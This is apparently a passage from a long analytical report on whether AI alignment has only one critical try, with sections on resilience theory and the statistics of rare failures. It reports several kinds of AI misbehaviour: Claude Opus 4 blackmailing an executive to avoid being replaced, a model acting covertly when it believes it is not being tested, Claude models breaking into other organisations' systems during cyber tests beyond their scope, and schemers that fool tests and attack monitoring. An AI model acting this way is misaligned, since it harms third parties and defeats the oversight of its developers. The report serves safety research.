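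NASA's engineers understood the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes. They could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth could reproduce the stress of a launch followed by 11 months without gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that learning from earlier work got the probe almost to Mars, but says it wasn't enough. He argues that AI developers understand their models much less well than NASA understood the probe, and that the step from harmless experiments to a superintelligent system will be larger than the one NASA faced.

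Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to make a different argument. France had learned from the First World War, and its new forts would have served it very well in that war. He imagines a French official who denies that France has only one chance, because there will be many clashes with German soldiers and the country won't fall as soon as one French soldier does. This is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it usually goes bankrupt only once. According to Yudkowsky, many critics make the same mistake when they answer his warning by pointing to all the experiments developers can run on weaker AI systems.

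The logic is sound, and it refutes the claim that there can be no critical try because most errors are survivable. But Christiano did not make that claim, and had explicitly agreed that alignment must work on the first critical try. Carlsmith had also accepted that there may be such a try, and treated what people can learn beforehand as a separate question.

### What the replies settled

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that his critics kept arguing that developers can learn something, when he had asked whether they can learn enough. One reply compares the critics to someone who, when a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, answers that sales help pay rent.

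Other readers answered that the disagreement is then about quantity, and that the essay offers no way to measure it. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose earlier criticism was part of the dispute, restated his position in these terms, saying that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He argued that work with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially, depending on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks thought Yudkowsky had pointed out many ways such work could fail but had not addressed the best reasons to expect it to help.

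Readers also questioned what the historical examples prove. One pointed out that Germany also had only one chance to get through the Ardennes and succeeded, so having a single try doesn't make failure likely. Another cited historians who say the Maginot Line did its job, which was to force the Germans into one decisive battle, mostly in Belgium, which the French army then lost. This makes the forts a poor example of a defence that failed under pressure, though France still could not fight the battle again.

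One reader asked whether Yudkowsky's supporters would call every extinction threat a one-shot problem. A useful answer distinguished a critical try from a deadline. If astronomers see an asteroid early enough, people can launch a mission to deflect it and, if it fails, send a better one. They have a deadline, but a failed attempt doesn't prevent the next. Launching a superintelligent AI is different because a misaligned system could stop its makers from trying again.

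Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, made the fullest attempt at a synthesis. He treats being a first try as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faces conditions that no earlier flight has met, while a space capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is hardly a first try. He argues that AI is closer to the first rocket, because developers often combine several changes in a new model and because the model may detect when the stakes change.

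Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI systems may help to build the next. The risk accumulates, so two independent tries, each with a one in three chance of failure, would carry a total risk of about 56%. He puts the chance of failure on the present course at 80% or 90%, citing commercial pressure, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might intervene. These estimates are personal judgements, and Marks could accept the same arithmetic but assign a much smaller risk to each try.

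Kokotajlo's account also suggests that developers could make a critical try less of a first try by testing systems in situations very like the real one. They could make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences, so that a misaligned system doesn't cause a catastrophe. Testing works only if a system behaves in the test as it would in reality.

### A system that can recognise the test

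Engineers can test a car by crashing it with a dummy inside because the car would behave the same way with a person. An intelligent system might behave differently in a test than in real use. Yudkowsky compares AI testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion. Both sides therefore need to know whether a system that behaves well when failure is harmless will still do so when failure would be irreversible.

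More testing may not help. Suppose developers think a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of having a careless fault that appears in 1% of situations, and a 10% chance of being a schemer that misbehaves only when it could succeed. They run 500 tests and see no misbehaviour. A model with the careless fault would pass all 500 less than 1% of the time, so they can almost rule that fault out. But a schemer that always recognised the tests would pass every one. The chance that the model is a schemer rises slightly, from 10% to about 11%, because the tests have almost ruled out one of the other possibilities.

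The result depends on the schemer being very good at recognising tests. If it sometimes mistook a test for a real opportunity, developers could catch it. To avoid this, it could behave well whenever it was unsure, but then it would miss some real opportunities.

A system's goals could also change without it planning to deceive anyone. Kokotajlo suggests that many AI systems working together for a long time might encounter arguments and discoveries that no test had included, and adopt different goals as a result. Their earlier good behaviour would have been sincere, but it would no longer predict what they did.

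The hopeful view is that developers can take small steps. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to manage the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next one. A commenter replied that this is risky with an opponent that becomes more intelligent at each step, because it may make a drastic move before developers have updated their defences.

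Small steps help if the danger grows gradually, or if each step gives information about the next. They help less if behaviour depends on a threshold. As one reader of *Irretrievability* observed, if people fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the power doesn't rule this out. Two successive AI models could have very similar abilities, yet only the second might be able to take over. A schemer waiting for this opportunity would change its behaviour at exactly that point.

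Experiments since 2025 suggest that models can often recognise tests. In May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

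The belief that a situation is a test can also change what a model does. In June 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it decided the situation was a test. This was a correlation, so something else about the runs might have affected both the model's belief and its behaviour.

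Apollo Research and OpenAI found stronger evidence of cause and effect that September. They trained OpenAI's o3 to consider a set of rules against secretive behaviour before it acted, and its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning to show less suspicion of a test, the model acted covertly more often. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

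This had become a practical problem by early 2026. The International AI Safety Report said models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Apollo found no serious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought learning much about its alignment would require substantial further experiments.

These findings support Yudkowsky's premise that tests can mislead, but they are weak evidence that current models are waiting for a chance to take over. All the situations were tests, including those the models judged to be real, and none gave a model a realistic path to power. A model might also behave better under test without any long-term plan, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera. The experiments also support Christiano, since researchers discovered and measured the problem while failure was still harmless.

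People can also become less careful when an AI system passes tests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a supervisor stops checking an AI system's work because it has performed well in the past. A schemer that behaved well while it was weak would benefit from this kind of trust. The paper's roughly 250 original scenarios were hypothetical, and a language model helped generate them, so they show how control might fail but not how often.

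### Christiano's position in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that OpenAI's non-profit foundation appointed Christiano to its board on September 9, 2026. According to the foundation's announcement, he also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

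In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano says he thinks there is a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he puts at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He describes these figures as a rough expression of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model. They imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk rises to about 6% in each of the next two.

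Christiano thinks AI systems may soon be able to do all of the research that improves AI, though this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of that point, they might improve algorithms more than researchers have since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he says recent incidents suggest this can lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. If developers build superintelligent systems without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of them permanently, and says most people could die.

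Christiano doesn't mention the first critical try in the statement or withdraw the claim that developers can learn from earlier failures, so the statement doesn't show that he has adopted Yudkowsky's view. In 2022 he already thought that AI systems might irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that catastrophically risky systems could arrive soon. A 15% risk over three years is also far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster on the present course.

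Christiano may have become less confident that change will be gradual. In a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, someone who had recently spoken to him reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. This matters to his 2022 argument because developers need time between systems to learn from each one before building the next.

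Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes developers can reduce it considerably by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards. The safety committee can require changes, up to halting a model's release, according to an agreement with California's attorney general quoted in the discussion of his statement. A commenter there said that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company. If the first critical try happens during training or internal use, halting the release would be too late.

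## Whether society can make more harms recoverable

Whether people can recover from a harm depends on their defences as well as on the harm itself. In 1666, a fire that began in a London bakery destroyed about 13,000 houses. A similar fire today would probably destroy only the bakery, because London now has brick walls, hydrants and a fire brigade. In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) give city fires and smallpox as examples of disasters that used to bring societies to a halt and no longer do. They define resilience as the capacity of a society or organisation to adapt in advance to unusual disturbances and to recover from them.

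This is a serious objection to step 2 of the critics' argument, that some AI harms are irreversible or too severe to bear even once. If better defences can make such a harm recoverable, developers could keep learning from failures while the rest of society limits the damage from each one.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, usually under central control. Resilience, in his narrower sense, means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. His chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives examples from medicine. A government that bans a drug is anticipating a danger, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases makes society resilient.

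Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, sets out his reasons. Nobody can know in advance which of many possible dangers are real, so a society that tries to prevent them all spends heavily on some that would never have occurred. Safety and harm also tend to come from the same things. A regulator who blocks a risky medicine may prevent some poisonings, but patients also lose any cures it would have provided. Finally, Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks. If no company may try an unproven method, the economy has fewer methods to fall back on when conditions change.

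Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer because they have more to spend on whatever goes wrong. *Searching for Safety*, in a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, compares two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed thousands. But California had also tightened its building rules after a 1933 earthquake. Tightening them was learning from error, as he recommended, but the rules saved lives in 1971 because builders had followed them beforehand.

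Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, but he thought anticipation was better when people knew what would happen, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention was enough, and then acted on that knowledge. He still preferred resilience if they could predict a danger but didn't know what to do about it, or knew what to do but couldn't predict it. He did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described a society so precarious that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. It said such a society would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover", but warned that the list of imaginable disasters has no end, so the society could use up its resources preparing for ones that never come.

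The worst AI harms fit this exception badly. Governments know much about how to prepare for a pandemic but not when one will start. For a loss of control over AI, they know neither when it might happen nor how to remedy it reliably. Wildavsky's rule would therefore favour resilience in the case where people are least likely to recover. The rule is based on how well people can predict a danger, but it should also take into account whether people would survive to learn from it.

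The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 shows how much trial and error can depend on anticipation. Within days, Wildavsky wrote to *American Scientist* to deny that the accident refuted his case for taking risks, since accidents are part of life (*Trial Without Error*, 1979). About half the reactor's core had melted, and the industry learned a great deal about training operators. It could learn this without much greater harm because engineers, planning for an accident they hoped would never happen, had put the reactor inside a containment building. The building kept nearly all the radioactive material in.

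Short accepted much of Wildavsky's argument but thought his preference for resilience went too far. The people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the experiment, so an experiment that benefits society as a whole can still be unfair. Short also noted that backups protect a system only if they don't fail together with the parts they replace. This matters a great deal for AI because thousands of organisations may rely on the same model.

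### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as electricity or the internet did. In slides on the paper, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

A new capability has no effect until people use it, and before they can, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Electric motors took decades to transform manufacturing because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them because that was quicker, its owners would shut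 it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, as the pair acknowledged in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight Institute. A terrorist doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. For misuse, the pair rely instead on the balance between attack and defence, which they think society can shift. They compare AI with programs that search software for security flaws. These programs have been far faster than people for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

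They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Still, society survived those attacks easily and had years to improve its defences. The precedent is good evidence that defenders can catch up, but it doesn't show that they will catch up before the first attack that society can't recover from.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments can keep attackers from getting dangerous capabilities. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, while the main techniques for building AI are public. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions delay attackers by a few months at most. A country that relied on restrictions alone would be vulnerable as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train models.

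In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains the lab's outlook with a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between new capabilities and their effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle take only the first seriously, while those who want AI to fit existing professions and rules take only the second seriously. Kapoor and colleagues say too few people take both seriously.

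They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their case doesn't depend on AI being weak. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is why they want defences that work even when a model is misaligned or controlled by someone who would misuse it. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences.

Their May essay attributes the neglect to how governments work. Building resilience requires funding from a legislature and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government handles poorly. A president can act alone to restrict AI companies, which puts the burden on the companies that create the risk. Funding may now be growing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But a commitment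 of the same size that the foundation announced in October 2025 also covered research into curing diseases, so the amount for resilience may be much smaller.

### Defences against a pandemic

Early detection lets health officials respond while an outbreak is still small. In the earlier example, in which each patient infects two others, 127 people have caught the disease by the sixth round of infections and about 2,000 by the tenth. Officials can trace the contacts of 127 people far more thoroughly than those of 2,000.

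Sewage monitoring can detect a disease before any doctor diagnoses it. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered the city's young children extra vaccine doses. Nobody in the city was reported paralysed. But those scientists were looking for polio, and a test for known diseases could miss an engineered one, much as officials in Tokyo missed anthrax in 1993 because they tested for something else. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample avoids this problem, though someone still has to recognise which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous.

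Warning also achieves little if nobody can act on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing biological monitoring failed, and plans for detection together with response and recovery. As the title suggests, resilience can also deter attacks, because an attacker who expects little effect has less reason to attack.

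Protective equipment works from the first day and against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. Suppose each patient would infect two people on average, and masks prevent 60% of infections. Each patient then infects only 0.8 people on average, and the outbreak shrinks. An outbreak with 1,000 new cases per round of infection would fall to about 100 per round after ten more rounds, instead of growing to about a million. If the masks prevented only 40% of infections, the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly than without them.

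Protective equipment has to be in place before a pandemic starts. When COVID-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Officials had distributed tens of millions during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. Reusable masks with replaceable filters last for years. At $30 each, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, excluding storage and spare filters. That is about a quarter of what Congress set aside for biodefence vaccines and treatments in 2004.

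Vaccines take longer. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the genome, but 326 days passed before Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved almost no time. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study obstacles like these. For example, they ask how regulators could speed up clinical trials, which take years.

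The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the 326 days to 100, and put the cost of its five-year plan at $3.5 billion. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about eight million COVID-19 deaths. But if cases of a disease double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. If masks and distancing limited each patient to an average of 1.1 new infections, one case would become about seven in that time. Fast vaccines could therefore make an engineered pandemic recoverable only if other measures slowed its spread first.

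### Defences against attacks on computers

Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. If attackers lock a hospital's billing computers, its scanners should keep working. Segmentation keeps services running only if operators trust it. In 2021 criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days, partly because it feared the criminals might also reach the pipeline's controls.

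Offline backups let an organisation rebuild what an intruder destroys. In 2024 the security company Sophos published a survey of almost 3,000 organisations recently hit by ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Recovery typically cost $3 million where the attackers had also damaged the backups, and $375,000 where they hadn't. Sophos sells security products, and organisations that lost their backups were probably worse protected in other ways, so backups may not account for the whole difference.

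Good backups would also shorten the queue for repair teams after a large attack. If four in five of the 1,000 hospitals in the earlier example could rebuild from their own backups, the 50 teams would need 20 days to restore the other 200, instead of 100 days to restore all 1,000.

Many organisations are making AI failures harder to recover from. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. If a power company's staff have forgotten how to run the grid without AI, the company can't recover from a failure just by switching the AI off.

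### Spreading power among many actors

Narayanan and Kapoor want many developers, regulators and users to share control of AI. In the 2000s, computer worms spread across much of the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If most companies used the same AI model, a single flaw could expose all of them. Several competing models would limit the damage, and competing regulators might catch one another's mistakes.

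Spreading power also makes it harder for any one AI system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it makes misuse easier. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and each model has an independent 5% chance of helping an attacker despite its safeguards. An attacker who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of getting help. A government that wants to limit both dangers has to decide which is worse.

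Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar conflict. They sort resilience policies into four groups. Three should help however AI develops: strengthening democratic institutions, improving governments' technical expertise, and building practical defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes open models and greater competition, which they say could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

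### When there is too little time, or nobody to recover

All these defences take time to build, and if institutions change slowly, they may not build them soon enough. Hospitals and water companies may need years to adopt AI-based defences, just as other organisations may need years to adopt AI, while attackers can use a new model the day it appears. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may start gradually and then speed up. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a fast-moving technology makes it even more important not to slow down defenders.

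Kapoor and Narayanan reply that slow institutions are a reason to start now. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they call government efforts so far underwhelming. They also think restrictions can help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. How much a few months help depends on the defence. In that time, a software company can fix a flaw and a government with a factory already running could stockpile masks, but nobody could fit better ventilation in most of a country's buildings.

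Recovery also requires survivors who can still organise it. Boin and colleagues describe a resilient society as one that comes through a disaster with its core institutions intact. Wildavsky's trial and error likewise depends on markets and institutions that can pass on what people learn. The defences above are therefore most useful if they keep an attack from growing large enough to make those institutions fail.

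Recovery is also harder against an intelligent opponent, because it can deliberately attack the things people need in order to recover. A virus can overwhelm a vaccine factory's workforce, but only by happening to spread there. Human attackers already target backups. In the Sophos survey, 94% of the organisations said their attackers had tried to damage the backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. A misaligned AI system that resisted correction would have the same reason to attack backups, as well as the monitoring and communications that people would use to organise against it.

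Seth Baum's *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from three examples. Venice's experience of the Black Death suggests that a society can benefit from both making a threat less likely and becoming more resilient to it. For AI and hostile extraterrestrials, making the threat less likely may work better than building resilience.

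Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system is very unlikely to get that far. They expect people to keep control of important decisions. They also expect existing safeguards, such as financial controls and safety rules, to stop a misaligned system at many points. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and argue that defenders can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

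They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further observations ruled out an impact. Observing the asteroid did not affect its path, but a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it.

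This answer concerns how likely a takeover is, and doesn't show that people could recover from a completed one. Defenders of resilience have a good case that money and preparation could make some pandemics and cyberattacks recoverable, but even for a pandemic, the masks and vaccine factories have to be ready before the first attack. For permanent loss of control, they rely on prevention as much as the critics do, though they would place more of it outside the AI companies.

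## Whether a record of small failures can bound the chance of a large one

To prevent a harm that has never happened, people need some idea of how likely it is. AI developers have plenty of data on milder failures, and on the far more common cases where nothing went wrong. According to step 3 of the critics' argument, no such record, however long, gives a reliable upper bound on tail risk. Statisticians and safety engineers studied the same problem in aircraft, reactors and epidemics long before it arose for AI.

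### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model has answered n requests without a serious failure. If each request had a probability p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls below 5% once np is more than about 3. So p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

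If an AI system handles three million requests without a serious failure, its developer can conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. At a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 serious failures every day. This may be tolerable if a serious failure means insulting a customer, but not if it means giving someone working instructions for starting an epidemic. To show that the chance of even one failure in the next year is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 years of use at the same daily volume without a serious failure.

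The result also depends on what counts as a trial. A billion conversations with one model provide a large sample for faults that occur at random in conversations. But if the fault is a hidden goal, every copy of the model has it or none does, so the billion conversations amount to a single trial. If ten successive models turned out to have no such goal, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the eleventh has one would still be 26%.

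The bound also assumes that every failure is noticed. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss one. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed another set of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, so the search could have missed anything Claude tends to overlook in its own behaviour.

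### Software that must almost never fail

Under American guidance, airliners should have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The guidance left out software faults. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a complex program met a standard like this.

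The best result a tester can get is a long run with no failures. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate would put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only a one in ten chance of 9,000 more. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first need to observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, provided the tests resemble real use.

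A tester could start with more confidence, but then most of the confidence comes from something other than the test. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours, a tester has to more or less believe it from the start.

Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first and are left with rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If an AI model had a fault that rare and a million copies were running at once, the fault would still cause an error in one of them about every two days.

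A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. To be sure that a repaired program is at least as safe as before, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. This is a problem for fixing AI systems after they fail, because a developer that patches its model every few weeks never builds up such a record for any one version.

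Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. So a risk isn't necessarily high just because a developer can't bound it. Engineers might build a program that meets the aircraft standard, but they wouldn't know that it did until people had used it for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini thought it better to avoid depending so heavily on software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, safety software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk also needed other protection.

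### When the model, the users or the attackers change

A failure rate is specific to a program and the setting it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

Anthropic's four cases among 481 million transcripts come to about one in 120 million. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 did things outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to capture a protected piece of data from a simulated network, that testers had deliberately given it internet access, and that the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. The comparison is rough because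 the two counts cover different models and somewhat different misbehaviour, but the average over hundreds of millions of mostly ordinary transcripts would have been a very poor guide to those 43 runs.

Attackers deliberately raise the failure rate. Ordinary users might hit a dangerous gap in a model's safeguards once in a billion requests, but someone who finds out how to reach it can do so every time and tell others how.

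### Forecasts from near misses

Counting only complete failures misses useful information, because a request that the model refused may have come close to succeeding. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request could produce 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each request in a small test. They then used the highest probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more requests.

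Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Making the sample ten times larger has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A developer could therefore predict a serious risk from a test in which no request succeeded.

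The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to higher scores.

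The researchers tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the most dangerous of up to 90,000. In the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

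Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Their predictions of when the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. They also forecast, with small errors, how often a model given different standing instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those choices may be weak evidence of how the model acts.

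This is good evidence against the strongest version of step 3, since a record with no failures can contain a useful warning. But Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and their attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion a day is a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the line to extend that far, but checking directly would require generating billions of requests. The method also works only if the behaviour has a measurable chance of appearing in the test. A schemer that recognised every test would show no such chance, so researchers would have no line to extend.

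### How quickly severe events become rare

Knowing how often failures happen is not enough to know how bad they can get. If there were a fixed number of minor accidents for every serious one, as in Heinrich's accident triangle, counting the minor accidents would be enough to calculate the number of serious ones. But for terrorist attacks, epidemics and some other disasters, the sizes of severe events more closely follow a power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent.

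An event a thousand times larger is a thousand times rarer if α is 1, and a million times rarer if α is 2. People rarely know α precisely enough to choose between such different answers. If records of 100 events give a best estimate of 1.5, the usual margin of error puts α between about 1.2 and 1.8. An event a thousand times larger could then be anywhere from about 4,000 to 250,000 times rarer.

A low exponent also means much of the expected harm comes from events nobody has seen yet. With an exponent of 1, accidents costing $1 million to $10 million do as much total damage as those costing $10 million to $100 million, because the smaller accidents are ten times as common. If accidents could cost up to $1 trillion, but people had only seen ones costing between $1 and $1 million, they would have missed half the expected damage.

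Aaron Clauset and his colleagues found that deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.4, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about 25 times rarer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next largest in a record of more than 13,000 deadly attacks. In 2013, Clauset and Ryan Woodard used that record to estimate that the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 was 11% to 35%. The range is wide partly because several different curves fit the data.

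Using only attacks up to 1998 gave similar results, so analysts could have worked out beforehand from smaller attacks that one on this scale was quite possible. This supports the hope of learning from smaller failures, although showing that a disaster is plausible is easier than showing that its chance is acceptably low.

The risk of a large epidemic is even harder to estimate from past events. In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated a tail exponent below 1 for the death tolls. A power law with an exponent that low has no finite average, so the average of past events keeps jumping upwards as larger ones occur. The real average must be finite because the world's population is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the largest epidemics. The death tolls of ancient plagues are guesses, though Cirillo and Taleb found much the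 same pattern when they varied them.

Drawing such a curve for AI incidents would mean relying on only a few years of data and assuming that the worst harms have the same sort of cause as the milder ones. Terrorist attacks of very different sizes have much in common, since people plan most of them and use guns or explosives. It is much less clear that a deleted database and a permanent loss of control belong on the same curve.

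### Counting the barriers that held

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk of a severe accident without waiting for one. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events partly melted the core at Three Mile Island.

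The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its accident precursor programme in 1979 to review incidents at nuclear plants and estimate how close each one came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. The NRC calls an incident a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

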